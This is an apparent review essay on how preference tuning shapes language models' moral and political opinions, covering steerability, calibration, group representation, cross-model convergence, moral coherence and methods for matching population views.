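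Some of the multiple-choice scores are also less reliable because they compare two low letter probabilities. In the six SFT runs that still gave the letters at least 80 percent of the probability, steerability was at most 0.9 percent. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so the size of chance variation is unknown.

The larger limit is that the experiment trained models only on one side of one value. Companies mix many kinds of data, some of which trains models to follow instructions. GPT-4.1 mini was already a released assistant when the experiment began, and was still highly steerable towards both sides, so ordinary post-training evidently hadn't destroyed that ability for these questions. The experiment shows that one-sided training can destroy it, but not how often this happens in the products people use.

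### Whether the model can't or won't

A model might fail to take a requested side because it can't tell which answer matches the request, or because it can tell but gives its usual answer anyway. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures, and the recognition test is meant to distinguish them. On most questions where steering failed, recognition had failed too, so "can't" failures were more common than "won't" failures.

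They then tried to repair the collapsed Llama models by training them only on recognition questions, with no instructions to adopt a view. Steerability rose from about 1 percent to 95 percent. The default stayed on the trained side 90 percent of the time, but only 35 percent of the time in the run trained towards short-term orientation. In prose, steerability ended at 6.63, slightly above its original 6.28.

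The speed of the repair suggests that the training made the other view hard to reach but did not erase it, so "can't" may be too strong. The recognition test has much the same format as the one-sided training prompts, with a question, two listed answers and a request to choose. A model that had learned to pick the individualist answer whenever it saw that format would fail the test even if it still understood collectivism, and the prose results fit this explanation. The recognition and steering prompts also share much of their wording, which the researchers acknowledge could explain part of the repair.

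The link between recognition and steering looks weaker still in a second dataset, which consists of survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans hold opposite majority views. Before training, the model recognized both groups' answers on only 13 percent of the questions but followed both steering instructions on 46 percent. One-sided training raised recognition to 33 percent but lowered steerability to 31 percent. If steering depended mainly on recognition, the two should have moved together. Recognition training still helped, as it had on the first dataset, raising steerability to 66 percent.

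### Learning a person's views from examples

A user can ask for a perspective by describing it, as in "put autonomy first", or by giving the model examples of what a particular person thinks. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) use "in-context steerability" to mean a model's ability to change its probabilities in response to new information in the prompt. They distinguish this from using examples to bring out something the model already knows, such as how to translate. Translation examples only clarify the task, while examples of a stranger's survey answers give the model information it could not have learned in training.

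Their test collection, Spectrum Suite, has more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. In one task, the model reads up to 21 of a person's answers to the World Values Survey and predicts the next one. The researchers compared the base versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B with the released instruction-tuned versions, which had been through the companies' whole post-training. This tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven. On eight ordinary tests of knowledge and ability, also given with examples, it raised accuracy in eight of 24 comparisons and lowered it in two. The tuned models could still use examples, but were worse at using them to override their existing tendencies.

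Spectrum Tuning, the proposed remedy, continues training a base model on sequences that contain a task description followed by many inputs and outputs, such as one person's survey questions and answers in random order. The penalty is the same as in pretraining, but it applies only to the outputs. When the model predicts the first answer, it has only the description to use, so it minimizes the expected penalty by matching the distribution of answers in the population. With each further answer, it can reduce the penalty by adjusting its predictions to that person. The table compares the three versions of each model on the World Values Survey task, which wasn't in the training data.

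| | Accuracy: base | Accuracy: instruction-tuned | Accuracy: Spectrum-tuned | Calibration error: base | Calibration error: instruction-tuned | Calibration error: Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.1% | 40.4% | 42.6% | 0.015 | 0.223 | 0.006 |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.1% | 40.6% | 44.3% | 0.020 | 0.191 | 0.017 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6% | 39.4% | 41.7% | 0.012 | 0.024 | 0.005 |

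Base and instruction-tuned versions are about equally accurate, but they differ greatly in calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Instruction-tuned Gemma's confidence was off by about 22 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for its base version. It predicted a person's most likely answer about as well as the base version did, but gave the other answers far too little probability.

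Instruction tuning worsened calibration for both Gemma and Qwen on all five tasks. Llama's instruction-tuned version was better calibrated than its base version on four of the five, an exception that Sorensen and colleagues don't discuss. The effect evidently depends on how a company trains its models.

Spectrum-tuned models were better calibrated than both base and instruction-tuned models in nine of 15 comparisons. They mostly matched base models' accuracy and put more probability on valid answers. On seven datasets of answer distributions, most of them from people, they came closer to the target distribution than base models in 10 of 21 comparisons and did worse in one. But they generally scored below instruction-tuned models on standard tests of ability, and they often ignored instructions such as a request for a five-word answer.

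The instruction-tuned models' average penalty on multiple-choice predictions was 2.62 times that of the standard Spectrum-tuned models, which are trained from base models. Applying Spectrum Tuning to the instruction-tuned models reduced this to 1.08 times. Post-training hadn't permanently removed the ability to adapt, but restoring it took 38,800 more training sequences. The survey task also gives the model 21 of a person's earlier answers, while most users supply much less evidence about a view. Someone who asks for a Catholic argument about assisted dying, for example, usually gives the model only the label "Catholic".

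### Whether a requested view is faithful

Naming a group in the prompt may change a model's answers and still misrepresent that group. Wu and Bodhwani propose measuring how far the model's default answers are from the group's real answers, then how far its answers are once the prompt names the group. Steering is faithful only to the extent that the distance shrinks. The result should also hold when the request is reworded, and answers should stay the same on questions where the group doesn't differ from other people.

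When asked to speak as members of a group, tuned models often exaggerate how much groups differ. *Emulate or Estimate?* asked three pairs of base and post-trained models to speak as members of six groups, including Democrats, Republicans and Protestants, in interviews about economic issues. An AI judge matched the replies to survey answers. Differences between groups were about 70 percent of their real size in the base models' replies and about twice their real size in the post-trained models' replies. The post-trained models were also further from people's real answers in every comparison. The base models were not very accurate either, since by total variation distance they beat a uniform distribution in only 11 of 21 comparisons.

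Part of this exaggeration of the differences between groups comes from the loss of variety within each group. Suppose 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another favour a policy, a difference of 20 points. A model that always gives each group's majority view will show a difference of 100 points, even though it has both majorities right.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found the same kind of distortion in four tuned models, using the General Social Survey in the United States and the World Values Survey in 63 countries. Political views explain about 10 percent of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real Americans, but explained 60 to 69 percent in the models' answers. Those are extreme cases, and the median excess was between 3 and 14 percentage points in nearly all the tests. Greater ability didn't solve the problem, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated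 more than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

Chen and colleagues also used the models to identify which group held an attitude most strongly, and the models picked the wrong group in at least half of the cases. Lost variety is a less obvious explanation for this result. For values across countries, the models also predicted individuals' answers 14 to 22 percentage points less accurately than a simple table of what people with the same characteristics usually say. The study didn't test base models, so it can't show how much of this comes from tuning.

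In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026), Zewail and colleagues asked several GPT models about the average person in each of 48 countries and compared the results with a survey of 93,198 people. The models systematically overestimated some moral values, especially care, and underestimated others, especially purity. A user who asked such a model for the moral outlook of a society that highly values purity could get an answer closer to the model's default outlook, with a few local details added.

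Other studies find that models show too little difference between groups. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities and concluded that the models misportrayed groups and flattened the variety within them. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) replaced the entire demographic identity in a model's prompt and found that its answers moved by less than 2 percent of their error. They didn't reliably move towards the group's real views, and race had the weakest and least stable effect.

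Whether a model exaggerates or understates the differences between countries can depend on the prompt. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) compared how far countries' answers differed from the international average in real surveys and in simulated ones. One prompting method exaggerated the differences in 33 of 36 combinations of country and model, another understated them in 33 of 36, and a third was within the human range in 20. Testing a single prompt therefore can't establish that a model stereotypes a country or that it represents one well. A model that gets a group's opinions about right may still portray its members inaccurately. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that models' self-descriptions differed systematically between demographic groups, both in how varied they were and in how many words marked the speaker as a member of the group.

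### Users who never ask

Steerability doesn't help someone who asks whether assisted dying should be legal and gets the default answer. The people least familiar with a debate are the least likely to benefit, because they may not know there is another view to ask for.

Users may also steer the model without meaning to. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) asked ten models about political issues in wording that favoured one side or the other. Changing only the contested terms, such as writing "death tax" instead of "estate tax", moved the models' stance by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale. Building a political assumption into the question moved it by 1.14 points. The change in terms reversed which side a model supported in 16.9 percent of comparisons for open-weight models and 4.2 percent for closed ones. When users described themselves, their stated ideology affected the answers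 more than their race, gender, age or education did.

This sensitivity to context is similar to what lets users steer a model deliberately. A more steerable model might therefore also be more likely to echo its users' views, unless it is trained to distinguish a request for a particular view from the way a user happens to word a question.

After Dierking and colleagues restored their models' steerability, users who stated no preference would still have got the answer the models were trained to favor nine times out of ten. Changing what those users see requires changing the default, which the researchers attempt with a separate method called stance-distribution matching.

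## Whether the models have converged on one ethical outlook

A model that always gives the same answer to a moral question may still disagree with other models, and its answers may have no principle in common. Three premises are needed to conclude that tuned models share one ethical outlook:

- Concentration: each model gives nearly the same answer every time someone asks it a given moral question.
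- Convergence: different models settle on the same answers.
- Coherence: those answers fit together across questions.

Models can each express a narrow range of moral opinions and still disagree with one another. If one company's model supports assisted dying in 96 replies out of 100 and another company's model opposes it in 96, each is highly predictable, but a user who consults both will find both positions.

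Convergence can also exist without coherence. Suppose three annotators, each with a consistent set of beliefs, consider three claims about eating meat.

| | Eating an animal that suffered is wrong | Farmed animals suffer | Eating farmed animals is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second annotator | Yes | No | No |
| Third annotator | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

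The majority's three answers contradict one another, even though each annotator's answers are consistent. If every developer tuned a model to give the majority's answer to each question, the models would all give the same answers, but those answers would not form a coherent view of eating meat.

Comparisons with base models and with people support the claim that the models' moral opinions are concentrated, at least in the answers they give by default. These comparisons provide much less evidence about whether the models have converged or whether their opinions are coherent.

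### Similar text from different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for convergence in answers to open-ended requests, such as a motto for a social media page or a metaphor about time. They had each of 25 models answer 100 requests, 50 times per request, then measured the similarity of the answers' embeddings on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto word for word.

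Answers to unrelated requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but they are a poor baseline for these scores because any two texts about the same subject would score higher. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those answers had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lowest scores between models.

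Some repetition remains under this stricter comparison. In Jiang and colleagues' data, pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. But that figure comes from comparing each model with itself, so it is better evidence of concentration within models than of convergence between them.

Schaeffer and colleagues also had an AI model label what 2,150 of the original answers about time, from 43 models, compared time to. About 90 percent mentioned a river. The models clearly converged on an idea, but people have compared time to a river since ancient Greece, and neither team had human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect some, but suspected that most of the submissions were AI-written.

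These results don't measure moral opinion. The 100 requests came from a larger collection that is 58 percent creative writing, and two models that choose the same river metaphor can still disagree about assisted dying. Responses that take opposite stances can also have similar embeddings.

### A shared lean in moral judgements

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compared 21 models from six developers on 116 short scenarios. Each model rated how wrong the action in each scenario was, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). Most of the actions violated one of the six concerns in moral foundations theory: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For example, a boy who laughs at an amputee violates care, and an employee who jokes with competitors about his company's bad year violates loyalty.

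The models on average judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than a representative sample of Americans in an earlier study did, and judged violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. Earlier research found that American liberals give the most weight to care and fairness, while conservatives weigh these moral concerns more evenly. The models therefore lean liberal, like the tuned OpenAI model whose answers Santurkar and colleagues found to be closest to those of liberals.

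But models that lean the same way can still disagree. Models from the same developer tended to give similar judgments. OpenAI's models were especially lenient about disloyalty. Meta's and xAI's models judged breaches of mere social convention, such as refusing to replace an old rotary phone, at least as harshly as people did, while the other developers' models gave such breaches average scores near zero. Larger and newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were further from the human average than most models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI.

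"Liberal" is also only a loose description of the pattern. In the theory, people who care more about harm tend to care more about fairness too. Models that rated violations of care harshly also tended to rate violations of authority and sanctity harshly, but their ratings for care and fairness were not strongly linked. Kirgis suggests that developers' efforts to prevent toxic output may explain the results for care, and that loyalty may score low because it often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for directly.

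Differences in post-training could explain why the models cluster by developer, but Kirgis tested no base models and so couldn't identify which stage of training was responsible. The comparison also uses average ratings, so it shows which way models lean but not how much their answers vary.

Other comparisons found disagreement between models. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials of ethical dilemmas with nine models and found that preferences about people's protected characteristics, such as race or gender, depended on the type of model and the dilemma. The ten models in Russo and colleagues' Reddit study disagreed somewhat with one another.

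### Swedish politics

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested six models before Sweden's September 2026 parliamentary election. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches and opinion pieces, and worded each combination neutrally, positively and negatively. This produced 148,302 prompts across the six models. An AI model rated each text from −2 (entirely against the proposal) to +2 (entirely for it), and the researchers averaged the ratings for each proposal.

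The table compares each model's averages on neutral prompts with those of the other five. The correlation measures how closely two models agree on which proposals they favour, and the difference is in points on the rating scale.

| Model | Average correlation | Average difference | Proposals with mostly neutral texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82 | 0.24 | 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 31 |
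| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.81 | 0.26 | 11 |
| Mistral Large | 0.79 | 0.26 | 22 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 0.77 | 0.43 | 77 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 9 |

The average correlation between models is about 0.85 when Grok is excluded. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral differ from one another by only about 0.18 points on average, which is considerable convergence among models from the United States, China and France. GPT ranked the proposals in much the same order as those four, but it usually wrote balanced texts on proposals where the other four took a side.

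Grok took more conservative positions than the other models on migration, crime and gender. On whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, it averaged +1.22, while the others averaged −0.03. In a Chalmers University of Technology press release about the study, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), researcher Moa Johansson says most of the companies seem to aim for inoffensive texts. She links Grok's difference to Elon Musk's stated wish for a model closer to his own political views. If she is right, a developer can deliberately move a model's positions away from those of the others.

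The similarity of the five models other than Grok is weaker evidence of a shared outlook than it looks, because models may write in favour of whatever proposal they receive. One of the paper's "neutral" prompts asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which invites support. No model wrote mostly against any of the 107 proposals. The five models leaned towards introducing a third legal gender (+0.83) but also towards repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), although these proposals are politically opposed. If the models followed the wording of the prompts in similar ways, their results would be highly correlated even without a shared political position.

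The finding that most models are in the political middle has a similar weakness, because a model can seem centrist by avoiding taking sides, by supporting proposals from both sides, or by holding moderate views. Bruinsma and colleagues measured the average distance between each model's positions and those of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. The centre-left Social Democrats were closest to all six models, but no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. The parties' positions were all coded as −2, −1, 1 or 2, so a model that always wrote a perfectly balanced text would be between 1 and 2 points from every party. The distances in the study were all within that range, from 1.45 to 1.92.

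Each model answered each prompt only once, at a temperature of zero, so the study measured consistency across writing tasks but not variation between repeated answers. The researchers had not yet finished checking the AI's ratings against human ones. The models could take other positions, since when the prompt told them to argue against a proposal, they did so 97 to 99 percent of the time.

### Several moral rankings in one model

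The results in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) challenge all three premises. The study used dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a runaway car should kill. Seven tuned models chose between every pair of 50 characters, with each pair presented in four wordings and both orders.

Some choices were circular. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B preferred to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But between the old woman and the athlete, it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman. The researchers tested whether a single ranking with random errors could explain such patterns and rejected that explanation in nearly all cases, even when they analysed each wording and order separately.

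They then fitted a statistical model in which each choice comes from one of several rankings. They counted the rankings as exp(−Σ π ln π), where π is the share of choices that come from each ranking. Two rankings used equally often count as 2, but a rarely used second ranking adds little. Human choices split 59, 26 and 15 percent among three rankings, which gives a count of 2.57.

| | Moral Machine | City populations |
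|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.18 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 3.03 |
| People | 2.57 | not tested |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 4.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The second column comes from a task in which models chose the larger of two American cities. DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, a difference that reflects confusion about Denver rather than differing values. A model can therefore produce several rankings without having several moral outlooks, and similar confusion could account for some of the moral rankings. DeepSeek-R1's 4.89 is also close to the method's maximum of five, and in tests on artificial data the method was less reliable with five rankings than with fewer.

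Gemma 4 comes closest to having one outlook. Its single ranking protects children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals, much like the most common human ranking (the correlation is 0.68). The second human ranking, which protects doctors, executives and law-abiding people, is absent from Gemma 4. Gemma 3 has two rankings, and neither resembles either human ranking. Although Google made both models, their overall rankings have a correlation of just 0.06, so knowing whom one would sacrifice is almost no help in predicting whom the other would.

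The two models differ in size as well as generation, so the comparison can't show why they disagree. Not all models disagree this much, since Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS had similar rankings. But the results do show that models from the same developer can have different moral outlooks, and that a model's average ranking may combine several outlooks.

### Whether the verdicts fit a theory

A model could be coherent by following a recognized ethical theory. Under consequentialism, actions are judged by their results, so harm from acting counts the same as harm from doing nothing. Duty-based theories often treat killing as worse than letting someone die, so they can justify some preference for inaction.

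Cheung and colleagues found that models strongly prefer inaction, which seems to fit a duty-based theory. The models were also more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. Someone could coherently believe in making sacrifices for others while refusing to harm one person to help several.

The same models' bias towards answering "no" doesn't fit any moral theory. If a model answers "no" when a doctor asks whether to withdraw a patient's treatment, and "no" again when asked whether to continue it, the model has advised against both options. GPT-4o was the only model without this bias.

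*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* tested how firmly 22 models keep to moral rules. In one scenario, killing a gang's leader is the only way to save hostages. For 19 of the models, the median probability of breaking the rule was below 50 percent. This is some of the better evidence for convergence, and it suggests a duty-based outlook.

The researchers then changed the scenarios by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or making the victims family members. The possible actions, the number of people and the basic outcome stayed the same. Most models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule, and spelling out the benefits had the largest average effect. The shift was about as large in models that kept strictly to rules as in those that didn't.

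No simple ethical theory explains all these shifts. Someone who treats rules as absolute wouldn't change their verdicts at all. A consequentialist who already understood the stakes wouldn't change a verdict when reminded of them, and an impartial one wouldn't favour family. Someone who balances several duties could defend favouring family, but would find it harder to justify changing a verdict because the description mentions "terrified screams".

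People don't consistently follow one ethical theory either. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios, respondents became 12 points more willing to break a rule for family, 11 points more willing after an emotional description and 8 points more willing when the benefits were explicit. But a model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas didn't necessarily change its answers on the same dilemmas as they did.

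### Whether the verdicts agree with each other

Models' answers might be coherent without matching any named theory, but tests of this have also produced mixed results. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' responses were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements cannot be upheld. This sensitivity makes it hard to infer a coherent outlook from one version of a test, but it could also hide an outlook that a better test would find.

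In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared the principles that models state with the choices they make. For instance, they asked models whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then whether a self-driving car should swerve into one person, or into two, to avoid hitting five. They measured how often a model endorsed each principle across ten versions of the general question, and how often its choices in particular cases followed that principle. On moral questions, the two rates differed by an average of 24 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 42 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

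Not every difference is a contradiction, since someone might accept the sacrifice in principle but oppose building cars that make it. Some of the paper's other comparisons match even less closely. For example, one general question is about human behaviour, namely whether people value looks over money in a partner, while in the matching cases the model has to play "Peter" or "Kate" and choose a partner.

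The values a model appears to favour also depend on the length of its answer. Nair and Wang inferred a model's ranking of values from its short decisions about everyday dilemmas, and again from the order of arguments in its long answers. The two rankings were weakly correlated. Rankings from answers with five arguments also matched those from longer answers poorly, although rankings from answers with 10 and 20 arguments agreed better. For example, a model might favour honesty in a short answer by telling a friend to speak up, but begin a longer discussion of the same dilemma with compassion.

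Tuning generally made the short and long answers modestly more consistent. This gives the coherence premise some support, since tuning seems to bring a model's values slightly closer together. The low correlations could also partly reflect the methods, because a decision between two actions and the order of a list are different kinds of evidence about what a model values.

### The ethics of the training method

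The method that produces models' answers might follow one ethical theory even if the answers don't. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, criticises "preference-based utilitarianism", an influential approach to AI ethics that aims to fulfil human preferences as far as possible. He uses the term for the approach in general, but RLHF is an obvious target for the same criticism. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) says that a preference-based approach dominates the theory and practice of alignment. A research brief from the Technical University of Munich's ethics institute, IEAI (2026), names RLHF as one of the methods based on optimizing for preference satisfaction.

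RLHF resembles utilitarianism in that it combines many people's judgements into one number and maximizes its average. But a preference utilitarian would count the preferences of everyone an action affects and give more weight to stronger ones. RLHF usually counts only a few annotators' comparisons, which don't record strength of feeling. In the earlier example of the brisk reply about assisted dying, two people objected strongly. A utilitarian would put their objections first, but RLHF would override them. An annotator's approval of a reply is also different from the good or harm that results when someone acts on it.

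Annotators may not be expressing their own preferences. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), they might extend the designers' judgements, provide independent evidence about moral or social facts, or have authority over what the model should do. OpenAI told the contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT what to reward, so they were at least partly extending the company's judgement. Maximizing their ratings would then mean applying the company's standards consistently, which isn't utilitarianism.

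The method's ethics are also separate from the ethics that a model expresses. If every annotator believed that lying is always wrong, RLHF would still maximize average reward, but the resulting model would tell users never to lie, even when lying would bring about a better result. Conversely, a company could write a utilitarian constitution and have an AI judge enforce it. The model would then give utilitarian advice even though nobody had added up any human preferences. By default, 19 of 22 models kept to moral rules, which suggests that the models this method produces don't sound especially utilitarian.

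The criticism therefore applies best to how developers settle disagreements. When they reward the answer with the highest average score, they make a moral choice about whose views count and how to combine them, even if preferences and utility never come up in the finished model's answers.

### Moral distinctions inside the model

Models might express similar views while still representing different moral concerns internally. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* found that base models already separate five such concerns, and it measured how post-training changed that separation. For each concern, the researchers found a direction in the network's activity that distinguished scenarios about it from other scenarios. They measured how well that direction separated Reddit posts about the concern from posts about ordinary social norms. The changes below are in standard deviations.

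Post-training affected the models differently. The separation for care grew by 0.35 in Llama 3.1 8B, and that for sanctity grew by 0.25 in Mistral 7B. In Qwen2.5 7B, the separation shrank for all five concerns, by 0.09 to 0.34. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B hardly changed. The increase for sanctity in Mistral 7B is evidence against the idea that tuning works by erasing the concerns that conservatives emphasize.

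The decreases may be partly an effect of the method. A network processes text in a series of layers, and the researchers compared the two versions at the layer where the base model separated the posts best. A distinction that tuning moved to another layer would appear to have weakened.

The researchers also tested whether the directions affect what models say. They strengthened or weakened each one while a model answered a questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, the answers shifted steadily as expected. Tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B responded more strongly to these changes than their base versions, while the tuned Qwen models responded only about a quarter to half as strongly as theirs.

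In these models, then, post-training mostly changed how readily moral concerns affect answers and did not remove those concerns. This fits with Dierking and colleagues quickly restoring views that one-sided training had suppressed. But a model can recognize that a post is about sanctity without giving sanctity any weight, so the results don't show that a tuned model still holds a range of moral opinions.

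### How far the argument gets

The evidence suggests that models' default answers tend to fall within a narrow range of moral opinions, but there are exceptions. Rewording a question can reverse a verdict that a model would otherwise repeat, and some models' choices in the Moral Machine dilemmas are better explained by several rankings than by one.

Many models lean the same way on many questions, but the evidence doesn't show that they have converged on one ethical outlook. Most follow moral rules by default, and most give more weight to care and less to loyalty than Americans do. Grok and the two Gemma models show that this agreement is neither complete nor inevitable. None of the comparisons across developers included the models' base versions, so they can't show whether preference tuning caused the agreement. Shared training text or imitation of the same assistants' answers could also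 have caused it.

The evidence that each model's moral views are coherent is the weakest. The models favor particular answers, and Gemma 4's choices fit a single ranking, but that does not establish an ethical outlook. A better test would be to ask each model repeatedly about logically connected claims, like the three about eating meat, and check whether its answers can all be true together. Without such evidence, it is more accurate to say that tuned models share some moral leanings than an ethical outlook.

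## Whether a model should match the population, and methods that make it do so

If tuned models share moral leanings and repeat them to everyone who asks, one remedy would be to train each model to give every answer about as often as the public does. The argument for this is that reasonable people disagree on some moral questions, and one model may answer such a question for millions of them. If it always takes the same view, that view gains more influence than the number of its supporters or the reasons for it justify. A model that gives each view in proportion to its public support would avoid this.

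Sorensen and colleagues supply most of the material for the argument that a model should match the population. They hold that AI systems should reflect and support human diversity, that exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation, and that RLHF wrongly treats people's differences as noise. But they recommend distributional pluralism mainly for modelling a population's views, and applying it to an assistant that gives moral advice is harder to defend.

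### Objections to matching

People can disagree about a moral question even when one answer is better. Suppose a question has a right answer, and a view held by 70 percent of people has a 70 percent chance of being right. A model that always gives the majority's view is then right 70 percent of the time. A model that matches the public advises 70 percent of its users correctly if the majority is right and 30 percent if it is wrong, which averages 58 percent. A defender of matching can reply that the lower average is worth accepting, because the majority-view model has a 30 percent chance of misleading all its users, while the matching model never misleads more than 70 percent of them.

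Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) argue in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* that disagreement matters even when a question has a factual answer. Learning that well-informed people disagree is often a reason to be less confident, and people who expect disagreement give better reasons for their views. A user who receives one randomly drawn view misses these benefits, because they come from knowing about the disagreement and hearing the reasons.

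Fazelpour and Fleisher also suggest that the right way to present views depends on how well justified they are. A balanced presentation may be best when competing views are equally justified, but a proportional presentation may be better when there is a justified consensus, because balance would amplify outlying views. Matching the population always presents views proportionally, so their advice supports it least on the contested questions that motivate it. If the three views on assisted dying were equally justified, their approach would favour giving each equal room over a 60/30/10 split.

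The claim about undue weight depends on how much people defer to a model, since they can also consult friends, books or another company's model. Sorensen and colleagues cite research in which opinionated advice from language models affected users' later judgements, so the concern is real. But a model with Overton pluralism would also keep any single view from dominating, and it would show each user the whole range. Such replies need care because they risk false balance, but that risk hardly justifies having the model pick one view at random instead.

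A model that matches the population also reproduces its harmful and mistaken views. In a society where most people accepted slavery, a model that matched public opinion would have defended it in most of its replies. Limiting the model to reasonable answers would remove the worst cases, but developers would then have to decide what is reasonable, and matching appealed partly because it seemed to spare them that decision.

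Counting everyone's opinion equally can give too little weight to the people who know most. Fazelpour and Fleisher give the example of labelling hate speech, where a majority vote can discard the judgements of the few annotators with relevant experience. Matching the population would keep those judgements, but only in proportion to the number of people who made them, regardless of how much they knew. Fazelpour and Fleisher also don't think that every minority position deserves preserving. They object to development practices that suppress *relevant* disagreement without justification, and a survey percentage can't show which disagreement is relevant.

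### Two people with the same dilemma

Two brothers separately ask a model whether to help their terminally ill mother travel abroad for an assisted death. Suppose 60 percent of the public would say yes and 40 percent would say no. If the model matches the public by answering yes and no at those same rates, the brothers get opposite advice 48 percent of the time. Nothing about their situations explains the difference, and neither brother knows that a random draw decided his answer.

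Two friends might also have given the brothers opposite advice, but a friend can explain their view and will probably still hold it next week. The model might reverse its advice if either brother asked again, so a user could keep asking until they got the answer they wanted. The developer could prevent this by having the model keep the same randomly drawn view for each user, but each person would then have a moral adviser chosen by chance.

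Drawing each answer separately can also produce a position that nobody holds. Suppose a model draws each answer separately, in proportion to the answers of the three annotators in the earlier example about meat. In about 30 percent of conversations (2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3), it will say that eating animals that suffered is wrong and that farmed animals suffer, but deny that eating farmed animals is wrong, a combination that none of the annotators accepts.

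These problems largely disappear when a researcher uses a model to simulate a survey, for example to test a questionnaire on 1,000 simulated respondents before paying for real interviews. Nobody acts on any single answer, and the researcher wants to know how the answers vary. A model that always gave the majority's answer would be useless. Sorensen and colleagues list piloting surveys and simulating social systems among the uses of distributional pluralism, but they caution that randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control. Even non-random human variety may not improve advice. When Kumar and colleagues trained models to imitate people's replies, raters mostly preferred the original model.

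### Adding a target to RLHF

Dierking and colleagues propose letting the developer choose how often each view appears while RLHF shapes the rest of the model's behaviour. They add a third term to the usual objective:

average reward − (1/β) × KL from the starting model − (1/η) × KL from the target

The target is a distribution over views, such as 60 percent for legalizing assisted dying and 40 percent against. A smaller η (eta) enforces it more strictly. In the best possible solution, each view's share is proportional to

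(share under ordinary RLHF)^(1−α) × (target share)^α, where α = β ÷ (β + η)

Suppose 58 percent of annotators prefer replies in favour of legalization, the starting model is evenly split, and all the replies for a given view earn the same reward. At a β of 10, the formula gives these results for a target of 60 percent:

| Strength of the target | Replies in favour |
|---|---|
| No target | 96% |
| η = 10 | 86% |
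| η = 1 | 66% |
| η = 0.1 | 61% |

With η fixed at 1, the share would never exceed about 67 percent, however high β went.

Dierking and colleagues prove that the target changes only how often each view appears. Among replies that express the same view, the relative probabilities are the same as under ordinary RLHF. A developer could therefore restore a minority view without making the replies that express it less clear or polite. But any narrowing within a view also remains. If the reward model scores religious arguments against assisted dying above arguments about pressure on disabled people, the restored opposition could be almost entirely religious.

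The practical version, called stance-distribution matching, departs from the theory by pooling replies to all the questions that involve a particular value, such as individualism. Estimating the shares separately for each question would take many replies per question. An AI judge places each reply on a seven-point scale between the value's two extremes. Training then favours positions that have been too rare among recent replies, with an effective window of 256.

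A model could meet a pooled target of 50/50 by always taking the individualist side on half of the questions and the collectivist side on the rest. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that pooling may be the more natural goal, because it doesn't require a model to change its stance when someone repeats a question. Pooling could keep the two brothers from getting contradictory advice. But everyone who asked about assisted dying might still hear the same view, and matching was supposed to prevent that concentration of influence.

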